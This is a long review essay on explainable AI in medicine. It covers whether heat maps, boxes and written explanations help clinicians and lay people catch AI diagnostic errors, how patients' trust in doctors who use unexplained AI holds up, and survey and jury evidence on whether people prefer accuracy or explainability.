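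Fracture detection is a good use for explanations. Suppose an AI examines 100 wrist X-rays, 20 of which show a fracture. It flags 25, including 18 of the fractures, and misses the other two. Without an explanation, a doctor needs about two minutes to check each X-ray, because she has to follow the edge of every bone. If the AI draws a box around the suspected fracture line, she needs ten seconds to see whether the line crosses the bone or is the edge of another bone behind it. She can check all 25 flagged X-rays in about four minutes and might reject six of the seven false alarms.

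The box can help her even if it isn't faithful to what the model responded to, because a break inside it means the wrist is broken. But the two missed fractures are among the 75 X-rays without a box, and she would need two and a half hours to read those herself. Even in this favourable case, the explanation helps her catch false alarms but not missed fractures.

A mortality score is much harder to check. Suppose a model gives a patient in intensive care a 34% risk of dying within a month, and the screen lists high lactate, low blood pressure and an age of 81. The doctor can confirm all three in a minute, and she might notice a mistyped age. But all three could be correct even if the real risk were 15%. To check the figure, she would need to know what share of similar patients die, which is what she was using the model to estimate. This patient's outcome wouldn't settle it either, because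 a death is only about twice as likely at a risk of 34% as at 15%. Somebody might have to follow a hundred similar patients to tell which figure was closer.

AI can improve physicians' predictions of treatment outcomes. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values explaining it. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They saw the prediction and the explanation together, so the prediction alone may have produced the gain.

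Moles and chest X-rays fall between these extremes, because the user can check the reason more easily than the diagnosis. A dermatologist can verify that a mole has grey patterns, but some harmless moles have them too. A box on an X-ray can direct a physician to a real shadow on the lung without showing whether the shadow is pneumonia. That may be why boxes helped when the advice was right but had no noticeable effect when it was wrong.

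The account risks becoming circular if researchers decide that an answer was easy to verify only after an explanation has helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoid this by setting the difficulty of the task and the explanations in advance. Medical researchers could similarly time how long clinicians take to confirm or refute an answer with and without the explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will reduce overreliance.

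### Thinking before the advice appears

If people skip checks they could easily make, changing the explanation may not be enough. Designers can instead use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that push the user to think, such as the enforced wait or recorded first judgement that Hatherley and colleagues suggest. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone did.

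A doctor who has already judged a lesion harmless will at least notice the disagreement if the AI reports a melanoma. If she sees the AI's label first, she may never form her own opinion. Looking at the image beforehand doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiment with boxes and typical cases, physicians had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, but they didn't have to record a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they were still wrong about three quarters of the time.

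Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. A hospital might therefore see the least improvement among the staff most inclined to accept advice without thinking, though this is a guess, since the experiment was outside medicine.

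Such designs also take time. The sleep scorers counted arousals more accurately when they used the AI as a later check, but they worked faster when they had its help from the start, and most preferred that. For the wrist X-rays, reading every image first would give the doctor a chance to find the two fractures the AI missed, but it would take more than three hours. She would also form her own answer before seeing the AI's, and Berger and colleagues found that people usually keep their own answer even when the AI disagrees and is right. A design that reduces overreliance could easily increase underreliance, so researchers need to measure both.

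### The explanations clinicians prefer

Hospitals and developers often ask clinicians which explanations they like. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia to rate explanations of predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. For each patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP list, a small decision tree and a readable model based on probabilities. They preferred SHAP because it was simple.

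These were the ten clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review who accepted the AI's prediction 86% of the time. Half of the predictions they saw differed from what had happened to the patient, and the clinicians knew that some would be wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The clinicians saw all three explanations together, so this isn't evidence against SHAP in particular. But Bergomi and colleagues measured how understandable and useful the explanations seemed, and clinicians could rate them highly on both and still accept most of the wrong predictions.

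In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several kinds of explanation while judging how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that followed clinical reasoning. Another kind let them verify individual lesions and find local errors, and their confidence in the system fell when they found one. A useful explanation should lower confidence when it reveals an error, but doing so could also lower its score in a survey about trust.

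Trust was also a poor guide in the 2024 melanoma study. Clinicians who were shown the system's confidence gave it an average trust score of 6.95 out of 10 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it wasn't. When they and the system both diagnosed melanoma, they trusted it more if its criteria matched their own. A match may be some evidence that the diagnosis is right, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that the clinician and the system share. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes made physicians considerably more accurate than typical cases did when the advice was right, but there was no clear evidence that physicians rated boxes as more useful.

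Explanations in a familiar format can also mislead clinicians. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press article, summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately. A differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that doctors routinely draw up, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

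## Can patients use explanations to judge an AI's answer?

Unlike clinicians, most patients have no medical training to compare an AI's explanation with, and many now read such explanations with no clinician present. DHInsights cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that one in three people use AI chatbots for advice about their physical or mental health.

Xu and colleagues' mole experiment tested whether explanations help people in this position, and a companion experiment tested doctors. *Nature Medicine* published both in August 2026, eight months after the preprint. The published figures that DHInsights reports match those in the preprint, which gives more detail.

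### Twelve moles each

Xu and colleagues recruited the 623 lay participants through Facebook groups and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Everyone first read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, which adds evolution, or change over time, to the dermatologists' four signs (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). They also practised on two moles and got feedback. After this training, they probably knew more about melanoma than most patients do.

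Each person then judged 12 photographs from a pool split evenly between melanomas and harmless moles. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only the model's label and confidence, and others to also see a heat map, three similar cases or a written explanation.

With the AI's help, people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, though they would have scored 83% by copying its answers. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore spared people some false alarms but didn't measurably help them recognise cancer.

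The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, compared with the bare label. Written explanations did both the most. Because there were only two possible answers, a 21.1-point drop in accuracy means that people agreed with 21.1 points more of the wrong labels. They agreed with only 13.4 points more of the right ones. (This comparison is a little unfair to the explanations, since people's unaided answers already matched at least 64% of the right labels, which left less room for an increase.)

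### Why the average favours written explanations

Everyone saw ten correct labels and two wrong ones. The average change with written explanations is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points. With the label alone, it is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12, or about 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding.

If the AI had been right less often, the result could have been different. Suppose it is right in a share p of cases and the effects in the table stay the same. Written explanations then give the higher average if

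13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), so p has to be more than 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%.

By the same calculation, an AI with written explanations makes people more accurate than they would be alone only if it is right more than about 61% of the time. An AI that gives only a label has to be right more than about 63% of the time. So by these figures, if an AI is accurate enough to be worth using, people are more accurate on average when it adds written explanations. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would always add them, even though they make people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

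The 58% figure is rough because the differences it is based on, 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 when it was wrong, could each be due to chance. Combined, they give stronger evidence that written explanations widened the gap between the results for right and wrong labels. The effects might also change if people noticed the AI making more mistakes and followed it less.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how likely a particular label is to be right. About half of the moles in the experiment were melanomas, but most moles that people photograph at home are harmless. Suppose people photograph 2,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, and the model correctly labels 85% of each kind, roughly as well as Xu and colleagues' model did in testing. It would label 17 melanomas and 297 harmless moles "melanoma", so only about 5% of its "melanoma" labels would be right, despite its overall accuracy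 of 85%.

If the effects from the experiment applied equally to both labels, written explanations would lead about 19 more people than the bare label to believe wrongly that they had melanoma, about one more to believe it rightly, and about 81 more to accept correctly that their mole was harmless. That could be worthwhile, since a doctor can correct a false alarm. But someone who reads a persuasive list of reasons why her mole is a melanoma could not tell from the list that melanoma labels are usually wrong.

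### Poor explanations and confident mistakes

Three dermatologists rated how accurately each explanation described the photograph and how well it supported a diagnosis. The researchers classed an explanation as low-quality if its average score on either was below 3 out of 5. The dermatologists agreed only moderately, so the division is rough. DHInsights describes some of the explanations as intentionally low quality, but the preprint doesn't mention any attempt to make them bad. The language model wrote each explanation once, and the researchers used it without selecting or improving it.

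When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations raised accuracy about 9 points more than low-quality similar cases did, and about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps did. When quality was high, accuracy did not clearly differ between the three kinds. This suggests that people were less put off by poor writing than by poor pictures. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe, possibly because a vague description fits more moles and so readers are more likely to find what it describes.

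When the AI was wrong, high-quality written explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than high-quality heat maps. The dermatologists could rate an explanation highly because it described the photograph well, even if the AI's label was wrong. One mislabelled mole, the one whose halves didn't match, was a dysplastic naevus, which is harmless but can look a lot like a melanoma. Xu and colleagues say the written explanations rarely included invented signs, but often included signs that were unclear or only partly present.

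The instructions to the language model probably contributed, because they told it to justify whatever label it received, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. It therefore couldn't mention features that counted against the label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident. An explanation that gave evidence for and against the label might do less harm, but they didn't test one.

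AI help raised people's confidence by less than two points out of 100 on average, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had help from a language model. At home, someone who is unsure about a mole may well show it to a doctor, so misplaced confidence could keep them from having the mistake corrected.

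Participants who reported experience of skin disease were about 7 points more confident than the others, but no more accurate. They were also more likely to be "deferential", Xu and colleagues' term for participants whose correct answers were all on moles the AI got right. They may be the participants most like real patients, though the study wasn't designed to compare them with the others.

Deferential participants were right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Their definition of deference makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, though the conclusion may be true. A participant who ignored the AI and misjudged both moles the AI got wrong would count as deferential, and those two mistakes would also lower her unaided score.

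### How the doctors differed

The companion experiment included 153 primary care doctors with an average of six years' experience. Their task was much harder than the lay participants' task. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, using an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), the rash of Lyme disease, or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

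Without AI, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 25.8 percentage points with the bare prediction, about 21 points with heat maps or similar cases, and 17.7 points with written explanations. The difference between the bare prediction and the written explanations could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays.

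*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), describes clinical expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice. On this account, a doctor checks the explanation against what she already knows, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it less than they seem to. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't become 21 points less accurate. And if a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has accepted bad advice without becoming less accurate. In the mole experiment, by contrast, everyone who switched to a wrong label gave up a correct answer.

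The doctors also seem not to have followed a lot of good advice. Even with the AI's help, they listed the correct diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%. They would have done better copying the AI's answer every time. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been reluctance to follow any advice.

Xu and colleagues say the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the tasks were so different. To separate expertise from task difficulty, they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher than among the doctors. This comparison is fairer, but the definition of "deferential" causes the same problem. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right in each case would have about a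 three in four chance of being wrong in every case the AI got wrong, and so of counting as deferential. Doctors who know more dermatology will count as deferential less often, even if they ignore the AI.

With written explanations, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful in practice even if the explanations don't improve diagnoses, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

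### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, about half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, then answered again after seeing it. The others saw the photograph and the AI's answer together, made a decision, and reconsidered it after the software hid the AI's answer. By the end, everyone had received the same information.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who saw the AI's answer first were half a point more accurate than those who answered first, and doctors were two points less accurate, but both differences could easily be due to chance. According to the preprint's abstract, however, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Both can be true, because the AI was wrong in at most about a fifth of cases, and better results in the other cases could have offset the harm.

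Xu and colleagues also found a higher share of deferential participants among those who saw the AI's answer first. Among lay people, the share was about 8 percentage points higher, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the four displays. The largest increase, 19 points, was among doctors with written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu describing this as particularly strong deference. But the 153 doctors were divided between four displays and two orders, so each group had only about 19 people, and 19 points represents about four doctors.

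Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is still a sensible precaution, given the evidence from outside medicine that such designs reduce overreliance. It may be harder to arrange for patients than for doctors. A hospital can require a doctor to record her diagnosis before the software shows its own, but a person who photographs a mole because she doesn't know what it is may have no opinion to record.

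### What a patient can check

The lay participants judged strangers' moles from a single photograph, without knowing the person's age or medical history. A patient knows much more about her own mole. She is also the best person to check many of the facts an AI relies on, such as her symptoms, her medicines and whether a relative had melanoma. If a written explanation refers to a mole that appeared recently, but she has had it since childhood, she can spot a mistake that her doctor might have missed, without any medical training.

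A patient may also notice what an explanation leaves out. The language model in the experiment had to skip any ABCDE criterion without visual evidence, and a single photograph can't show whether a mole has changed. Suppose the explanation for a "harmless" label mentions only an even colour and a smooth border, but the patient knows that the mole has doubled in size since the spring. She has a good reason to see a doctor, because the explanation leaves out one of the main warning signs. But she has to know that change matters to recognise this, so a short lesson on warning signs might help her as much as the explanation.

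A patient can also easily check whether the signs in an explanation are visible, but this may tell her much less. Anyone can see that the two halves of a mole don't match, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. To learn much from the signs, she would have to know how common they are in harmless moles, and most patients don't.

Xu and colleagues suggest that similar cases might be safer for the public than written explanations, because they encourage people to compare pictures instead of passively accepting an answer. Their results only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, similar cases did less harm than written explanations but more than heat maps or the label alone, and these differences could be due to chance. Showing patients both the most similar melanomas and the most similar harmless moles, instead of only cases with the predicted label, would let them compare the two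 diagnoses, but the researchers didn't test that.

A patient might also look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. An app could assess her photograph and her questionnaire answers separately, and tell her whether the two assessments agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a display like this outside medicine, with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments.

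People who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more often, but seeing that they disagreed didn't change people's decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence of a correct answer. The participants had no obvious way of knowing this, and agreement probably is a good sign in many real systems, so it's understandable that they found it reassuring. It is more surprising that disagreement had no effect. Patients may behave differently when their health is at stake, but developers shouldn't assume that showing people conflicting evidence will make them more careful.

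Contradictions within one explanation may be easier to use. Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which inconsistencies in an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. A patient doesn't need medical knowledge to notice that a chatbot calls her mole symmetrical in one sentence and lopsided in the next. She can also ask the same question again, or take another photograph in better light. If the answer changes, she has reason not to put much weight on either version. She learns less from an unchanged answer, because a model can easily repeat a mistake.

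These checks are better at exposing a bad answer than at confirming a good one. To rule out a mistake, a patient would have to know what else could look the same and how to tell the difference, which is the knowledge she wanted from the AI.

A patient usually doesn't need to settle the diagnosis herself. Xu and colleagues point out that choosing between "melanoma" and "harmless" may not reflect how people normally decide whether a mole needs medical attention. If she believes a wrong "melanoma" label, she may have a frightening week and an unnecessary appointment, but if she believes a wrong "harmless" label, she may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread. A patient who is worried about a changing mole should therefore have it examined, even if the explanation for a "harmless" label looks sensible.

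Xu told Columbia DBMI that AI for the public should prepare patients for a conversation with a doctor instead of giving them a verdict. It could help a patient set out what she has noticed, what she has learned, what is still uncertain and what she wants to ask. This would use her knowledge of her own body and leave the diagnosis to someone who can examine her. The proposal is untested. The participants in the mole experiment never spoke to a doctor, so the experiment can't show whether someone who has read a persuasive wrong explanation would change her mind after talking to one.

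## Do patients lose trust in clinicians who cannot explain an AI?

Patients often hear about an AI's output from a clinician, who may not know how the AI reached it. Some authors fear that patients will then trust the clinician less. They argue that patients trust clinicians partly because clinicians can give reasons for what they recommend, and a clinician who relies on a black box can't explain its output.

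Astromske, Peicius and Astromskis ask how people can trust their lives to "decisions whose pathways are unknown and impenetrable". They warn that patients without such trust may have little reason to see a doctor or tell her anything sensitive. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote them in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 papers. They also quote Wadden, who can easily imagine a patient who trusts a doctor in most circumstances, but not when the doctor hands part of a decision to an AI.

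Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who can't explain their decisions will "erode the effective and respectful care" they give, even if the black box is reliable. He says an explanation can keep a patient from denying a diagnosis and preserve some dignity for someone who has just had bad news. He makes exceptions for patients in desperate situations and for AI that works like a spellchecker, whose suggestions the doctor can confirm for herself.

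### When doctors have no explanation to give

Hearing a doctor's reasons plausibly helps patients trust her, but they may also trust her because of her training, because she treated them well last time, or because she will answer for her mistakes. If these matter more than her reasons, patients may hardly mind that she can't explain an AI tool she uses.

Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors already work without many explanations. Some illnesses are idiopathic, meaning nobody knows their cause. Doctors reach other diagnoses by exclusion, after ruling out everything else that fits. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They think it would be unreasonable for patients to trust only doctors who can give a perfectly accurate causal account of an illness, and note that patients differ widely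 in how much detail they want.

One weakness of this comparison is that a doctor who doesn't know what caused an illness can usually still say why she thinks the patient has it, for example because certain tests came back negative. With a black box, she may know a lot about melanoma but not why the model classified a particular mole as melanoma. The estimate also covers only how often patients go without an explanation, not whether they trust their doctors less as a result.

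Drugs and laboratory tests are a closer comparison, since doctors rarely explain to patients how either works. Someone waiting for a blood test result probably wants to know what it means for her health, not which chemical reaction produced it. Patients may not ask how a drug or test works because they assume somebody understands it, but they don't seem to think less of a doctor who can't explain it.

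### Four things a doctor can tell a patient

A doctor who used an AI can tell the patient that she used it and why she recommends a treatment. She can also say how well the AI performs, for example how many melanomas it missed in tests on people with similar skin. If the AI is a black box, the only thing she can't give is a trustworthy account of how it reached its output.

The law also sometimes separates telling patients that an AI was used from explaining how it works. *The Right to Explanation in AI*, a paper on Quebec law, argues that if an automated system alone made a diagnosis or treatment decision, the doctor would probably have to tell the patient so and explain how the system reached it. Telling the patient is easy, but the paper expects explaining the system to be nearly impossible in many cases.

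Telling patients about an AI could affect their trust even without an explanation of how it works. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about health care facilities using AI to help with diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those who said they knew nothing about AI. Mentioning AI therefore doesn't seem to put most patients off, but they were asked about facilities and might react differently to their own doctor using it.

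McCradden and Stedman (2024) make the most developed case for explaining the decision instead of the model in *Explaining decisions without explainability*. They argue that post-hoc explanations are not enough for good clinical decisions and may not be necessary. Doctors have a legal duty to make reasonable decisions, and the standard is what a similar doctor with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances. A decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. To defend it, the doctor has to show how she weighed all the available evidence, including what she knew about the patient, and McCradden and Stedman advise her to write those reasons down. They worry that demanding explanations of the AI draws attention away from the patient's wishes and circumstances.

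In one of their examples, an AI that predicts whether patients are ready to go home gives two patients the same result. One lives in the city centre and has private insurance. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when she needs it. Suppose that 5% of patients with this result get worse within two days of going home. The city patient can return quickly, so suppose that her chance of serious harm if she gets worse is 1%, compared with 20% for the rural patient. Sending home 10,000 patients of each kind would then seriously harm 5 city patients (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01) and 100 rural patients (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20). A doctor could reasonably send the city patient home and keep the rural patient in hospital, and she could explain both decisions fully without knowing how the AI made its prediction.

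### When the AI's output is the main reason

This approach works best when the AI's output is one consideration among several. Suppose instead that a dermatologist sees nothing wrong with a mole but recommends removing it because the model labels it a melanoma. She can tell the patient that the model detects some melanomas that doctors miss and that removing a mole is a small operation. Those are good reasons if both are true, but she can't tell the patient what is wrong with the mole.

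*Lost in digitalization*, a paper on patients as individuals, makes a similar objection to the philosophers Bjerring and Busch's argument that the doctor still makes the final decision and can fit the AI's advice to the patient. According to the paper, she has to understand both the AI's rationale and the patient's point of view to do this, and a black box may not give her that rationale. The paper adds that time pressure and commercial interests may exclude her from the decision altogether.

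Blackman and Veerapen think the doctor can do without the AI's explanation, because she can use her other knowledge to explain a treatment plan to the patient, and if she has none to base the plan on, she couldn't assess the AI's explanation anyway. But many doctors will be between these two cases, like the dermatologist, who knows a great deal about moles and still let the model change her mind. An explanation might have pointed her to something she could check and then show the patient.

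McCradden and Stedman's advice about ChatGPT avoids this problem. They suggest that a doctor who has consulted it ask whether her decision would seem reasonable if a similar doctor had made it without ChatGPT. Under this test, the AI can help her choose between decisions that are already defensible, but it can't justify one that no other doctor would consider. Her patients would always get an explanation, but they would lose the benefit of an AI that noticed something doctors don't. McCradden and Stedman have in mind a tool that no regulator has approved for medical use, so they might let a well-tested one carry more weight.

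### Two juries that preferred accuracy

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered how to trade an AI's accuracy against its explanations. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 people chosen to resemble the population of England. Over five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI. For each use, they voted anonymously on which of three systems the organisation concerned should choose. One system gave a "partial explanation", which told people which inputs were important but not how they mattered.

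| Use of AI | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys with patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For health care, jurors overwhelmingly preferred the system that gave no explanation. They saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis because doctors don't normally explain one. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they won, "not which order the balls come up". A rejected job applicant or an offender, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better in future.

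In the kidney scenario, the jurors still considered it an essential part of the doctor's job to tell patients the decision and answer their questions. Thirteen of the 36 also thought it at least fairly important for the patient to get an explanation of the automated decision. Some jurors worried about who would be responsible for a fatal mistake, and one feared that doctors would follow wrong advice from a machine that is nearly always right, especially if it gave no explanation.

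Some features of the design may have led jurors to favour accuracy. In the health scenarios, they heard from witnesses close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Van der Veer and colleagues also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. The jurors had to assume that a more accurate AI explains less, which Rudin disputes.

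Doctors may care more about explanations than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up accuracy for it. Patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement about their health, and doctors are the ones who usually make that judgement and answer for it.

### Danes who preferred explanations

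A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to make 12 choices, each time picking one of three AI systems for hospitals or rejecting all three. The systems differed in six ways, and the researchers calculated from people's choices how much each difference mattered. Having a physician responsible for the decision made up 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

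The calculation gives each feature a score, and people are more likely to choose a system with a higher total. On average, a system scored 1.106 if its decisions were as explainable as a physician's, −0.270 if they were less explainable, and −0.836 if there was no explanation. It scored 0.267 for performing significantly better than a physician and −0.319 for performing equally well. In the standard model for such surveys, the chance that someone picks system A over system B is

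1 / (1 + e^(B's total − A's total))

A system that performs as well as a physician and is just as explainable has a total of 0.787. One that performs significantly better but has no explanation, and is otherwise the same, has a total of −0.569. Someone with average scores would therefore choose the explainable system about 80% of the time. If the first system is less explainable than a physician, its total drops to −0.589 and the choice is about even.

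The Danes split evenly on the choice most like the one the jurors faced, between a partly explained system that matched experts and an unexplained one that beat them. The jurors chose the unexplained system by 31 votes to 5 and 33 to 2. Ploug and colleagues say that performance probably carried little weight with the Danes because none of the systems they were shown did worse than a physician. That can't fully account for the gap, since neither of the jurors' systems did worse than a human expert either. Five days of evidence may have given the jurors a clearer idea of the harm mistakes do than the Danes got from only reading the words "significantly better" on a screen.

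The survey also suggests that a responsible doctor matters more to people than an explained AI. The score was 1.900 if a physician was responsible for the decision and −1.900 if the system was. By the same formula, about 87% of the time people would choose an unexplained system with a physician responsible over a fully explained system that was itself responsible. This fits McCradden and Stedman's view that the doctor's decision is what needs justifying. But people with more trust in health care and technology didn't give explanation significantly less weight, though one might expect them to if they were content to leave the AI to their doctors.

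Dermatology patients also valued explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which patients gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). The gap was wider among patients who had already used AI (29.5% and 16.0%), so experience with AI doesn't seem to make people care less about explanations. Of all respondents, 41.6% said they wouldn't rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

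### Wanting both

The results depend heavily on whether people must give up accuracy to get an explanation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), 2,475 people in the United States and Britain took part in seven studies. When participants rated explainability by itself, they gave it an average importance of at least 3.7 out of 5, even for an AI that was 90% accurate. When they had to trade it against accuracy, they preferred accuracy on average. When the stakes were high, people considered explanations more important but were also more willing to sacrifice them for accuracy, though the effect of the stakes on this trade-off was extremely small in the largest study, which had 1,344 participants.

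The preference for accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but couldn't be explained at all and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want. Only one of the five uses in the trade-off studies, allocating vaccines, was medical.

One of the earlier studies is more relevant to doctors. Nussberger and colleagues told half of 170 participants that an AI made recommendations to a person, and the other half that it decided on the person's behalf. The two groups did not differ significantly in how important they rated explanations. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that people stop wanting an explainable AI once a human makes the decision.

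In discussion groups, people often ask for a human as well. Kuo and colleagues include an Australian study of 50 women aged 50 to 74, who broadly accepted AI in breast screening on condition that it performed well and people remained involved. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals to find out what staff, patients and others needed to know about clinical AI. Human review of automated decisions was the most critical item, for 84% of participants. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits barely changed how much transparency participants required. The workshops are weak evidence about patients, since only six of the 31 panel members took part as patients, carers or parents.

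### Choosing an AI and trusting a doctor

A patient may prefer an explained AI and still trust a doctor who uses an unexplained one. Blackman and Veerapen cite the citizens' juries as empirical proof that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones. But the jurors voted on which system an organisation should choose. They didn't say how much they would trust a doctor who used it, and nobody observed them with such a doctor.

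Astromske and her co-authors predict that patients will stay away from doctors or withhold information. To test this prediction, researchers would have to record what patients do after a consultation, such as whether they come back, follow the advice and answer personal questions. None of these juries, surveys and workshops recorded this, and none varied only the doctor's ability to explain the AI.

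An experiment could show each patient one of two versions of the same consultation. In both, the doctor would say that she had used an AI, report how well it performs, and give the same reasons for the same treatment. In one, she would also explain how the AI reached its output, and in the other she would admit that she didn't know. Any difference in trust between the two groups would be due to the explanation or the admission. Comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't can't show whether the missing explanation reduces trust, because patients may object to AI for other reasons, such as suspecting that the doctor is being lazy.

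The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A doctor who admits that she doesn't know how a program reached its answer may seem incompetent to some patients and honest to others. Patients may also distrust black-box AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's judgement. Few of them could say how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma at a glance, yet they may feel that they understand her and not the machine.

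### Trust that the advice deserves

Even if explanations did raise trust, patients would benefit only if the advice was reliable enough to deserve the added trust. In the University of Adelaide article *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024), McCradden says that clinicians typically believe they are getting an explanation when they see a heat map or a list of reasons. A doctor who believes this could sincerely tell a patient that the program found an irregular border on a mole, when it had responded to a ruler in the photo. The patient would then trust the doctor more because of a reason the program never used.

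That could do harm if doubt would have led the patient to get a second opinion. Suppose doctors who use a model to help them assess moles tell 1,000 patients that their moles are harmless, but 10 of those patients have melanoma. Without an explanation, 20% of the patients are uneasy enough to see another doctor, who always gets the diagnosis right. With an explanation, only 5% are. If the patients with melanoma are as likely as the rest to see another doctor, the explanations save 150 appointments, but second opinions catch an average of 0.5 melanomas instead of 2. If the explanations had reassured only the patients whose moles really were harmless, they would have saved almost as many appointments, and second opinions would still have caught an average of 2 melanomas.

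More trust can also help patients. A frightened patient with melanoma may refuse an operation until her doctor points to the irregular border, and that explanation could save her life even if the model ignored the border. But the same explanation would be just as persuasive to a patient whose harmless mole the model had mislabelled. Whether such explanations help patients depends on how often the doctor is right when giving them.

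Patients may learn whether their trust was warranted only after something has gone wrong. British health care organisations have a legal duty to be open with patients who have come to harm, and *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that the problem of explaining decisions made with opaque AI is especially acute in these cases. A doctor who relied on a black box can still tell the patient what it reported, what else she considered and why she followed it. But if she originally gave a plausible reason for the AI's answer instead of saying that she didn't know how it was reached, she may have to tell the patient that the model never used that reason.

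## Can validation and warnings of uncertainty replace explanations?

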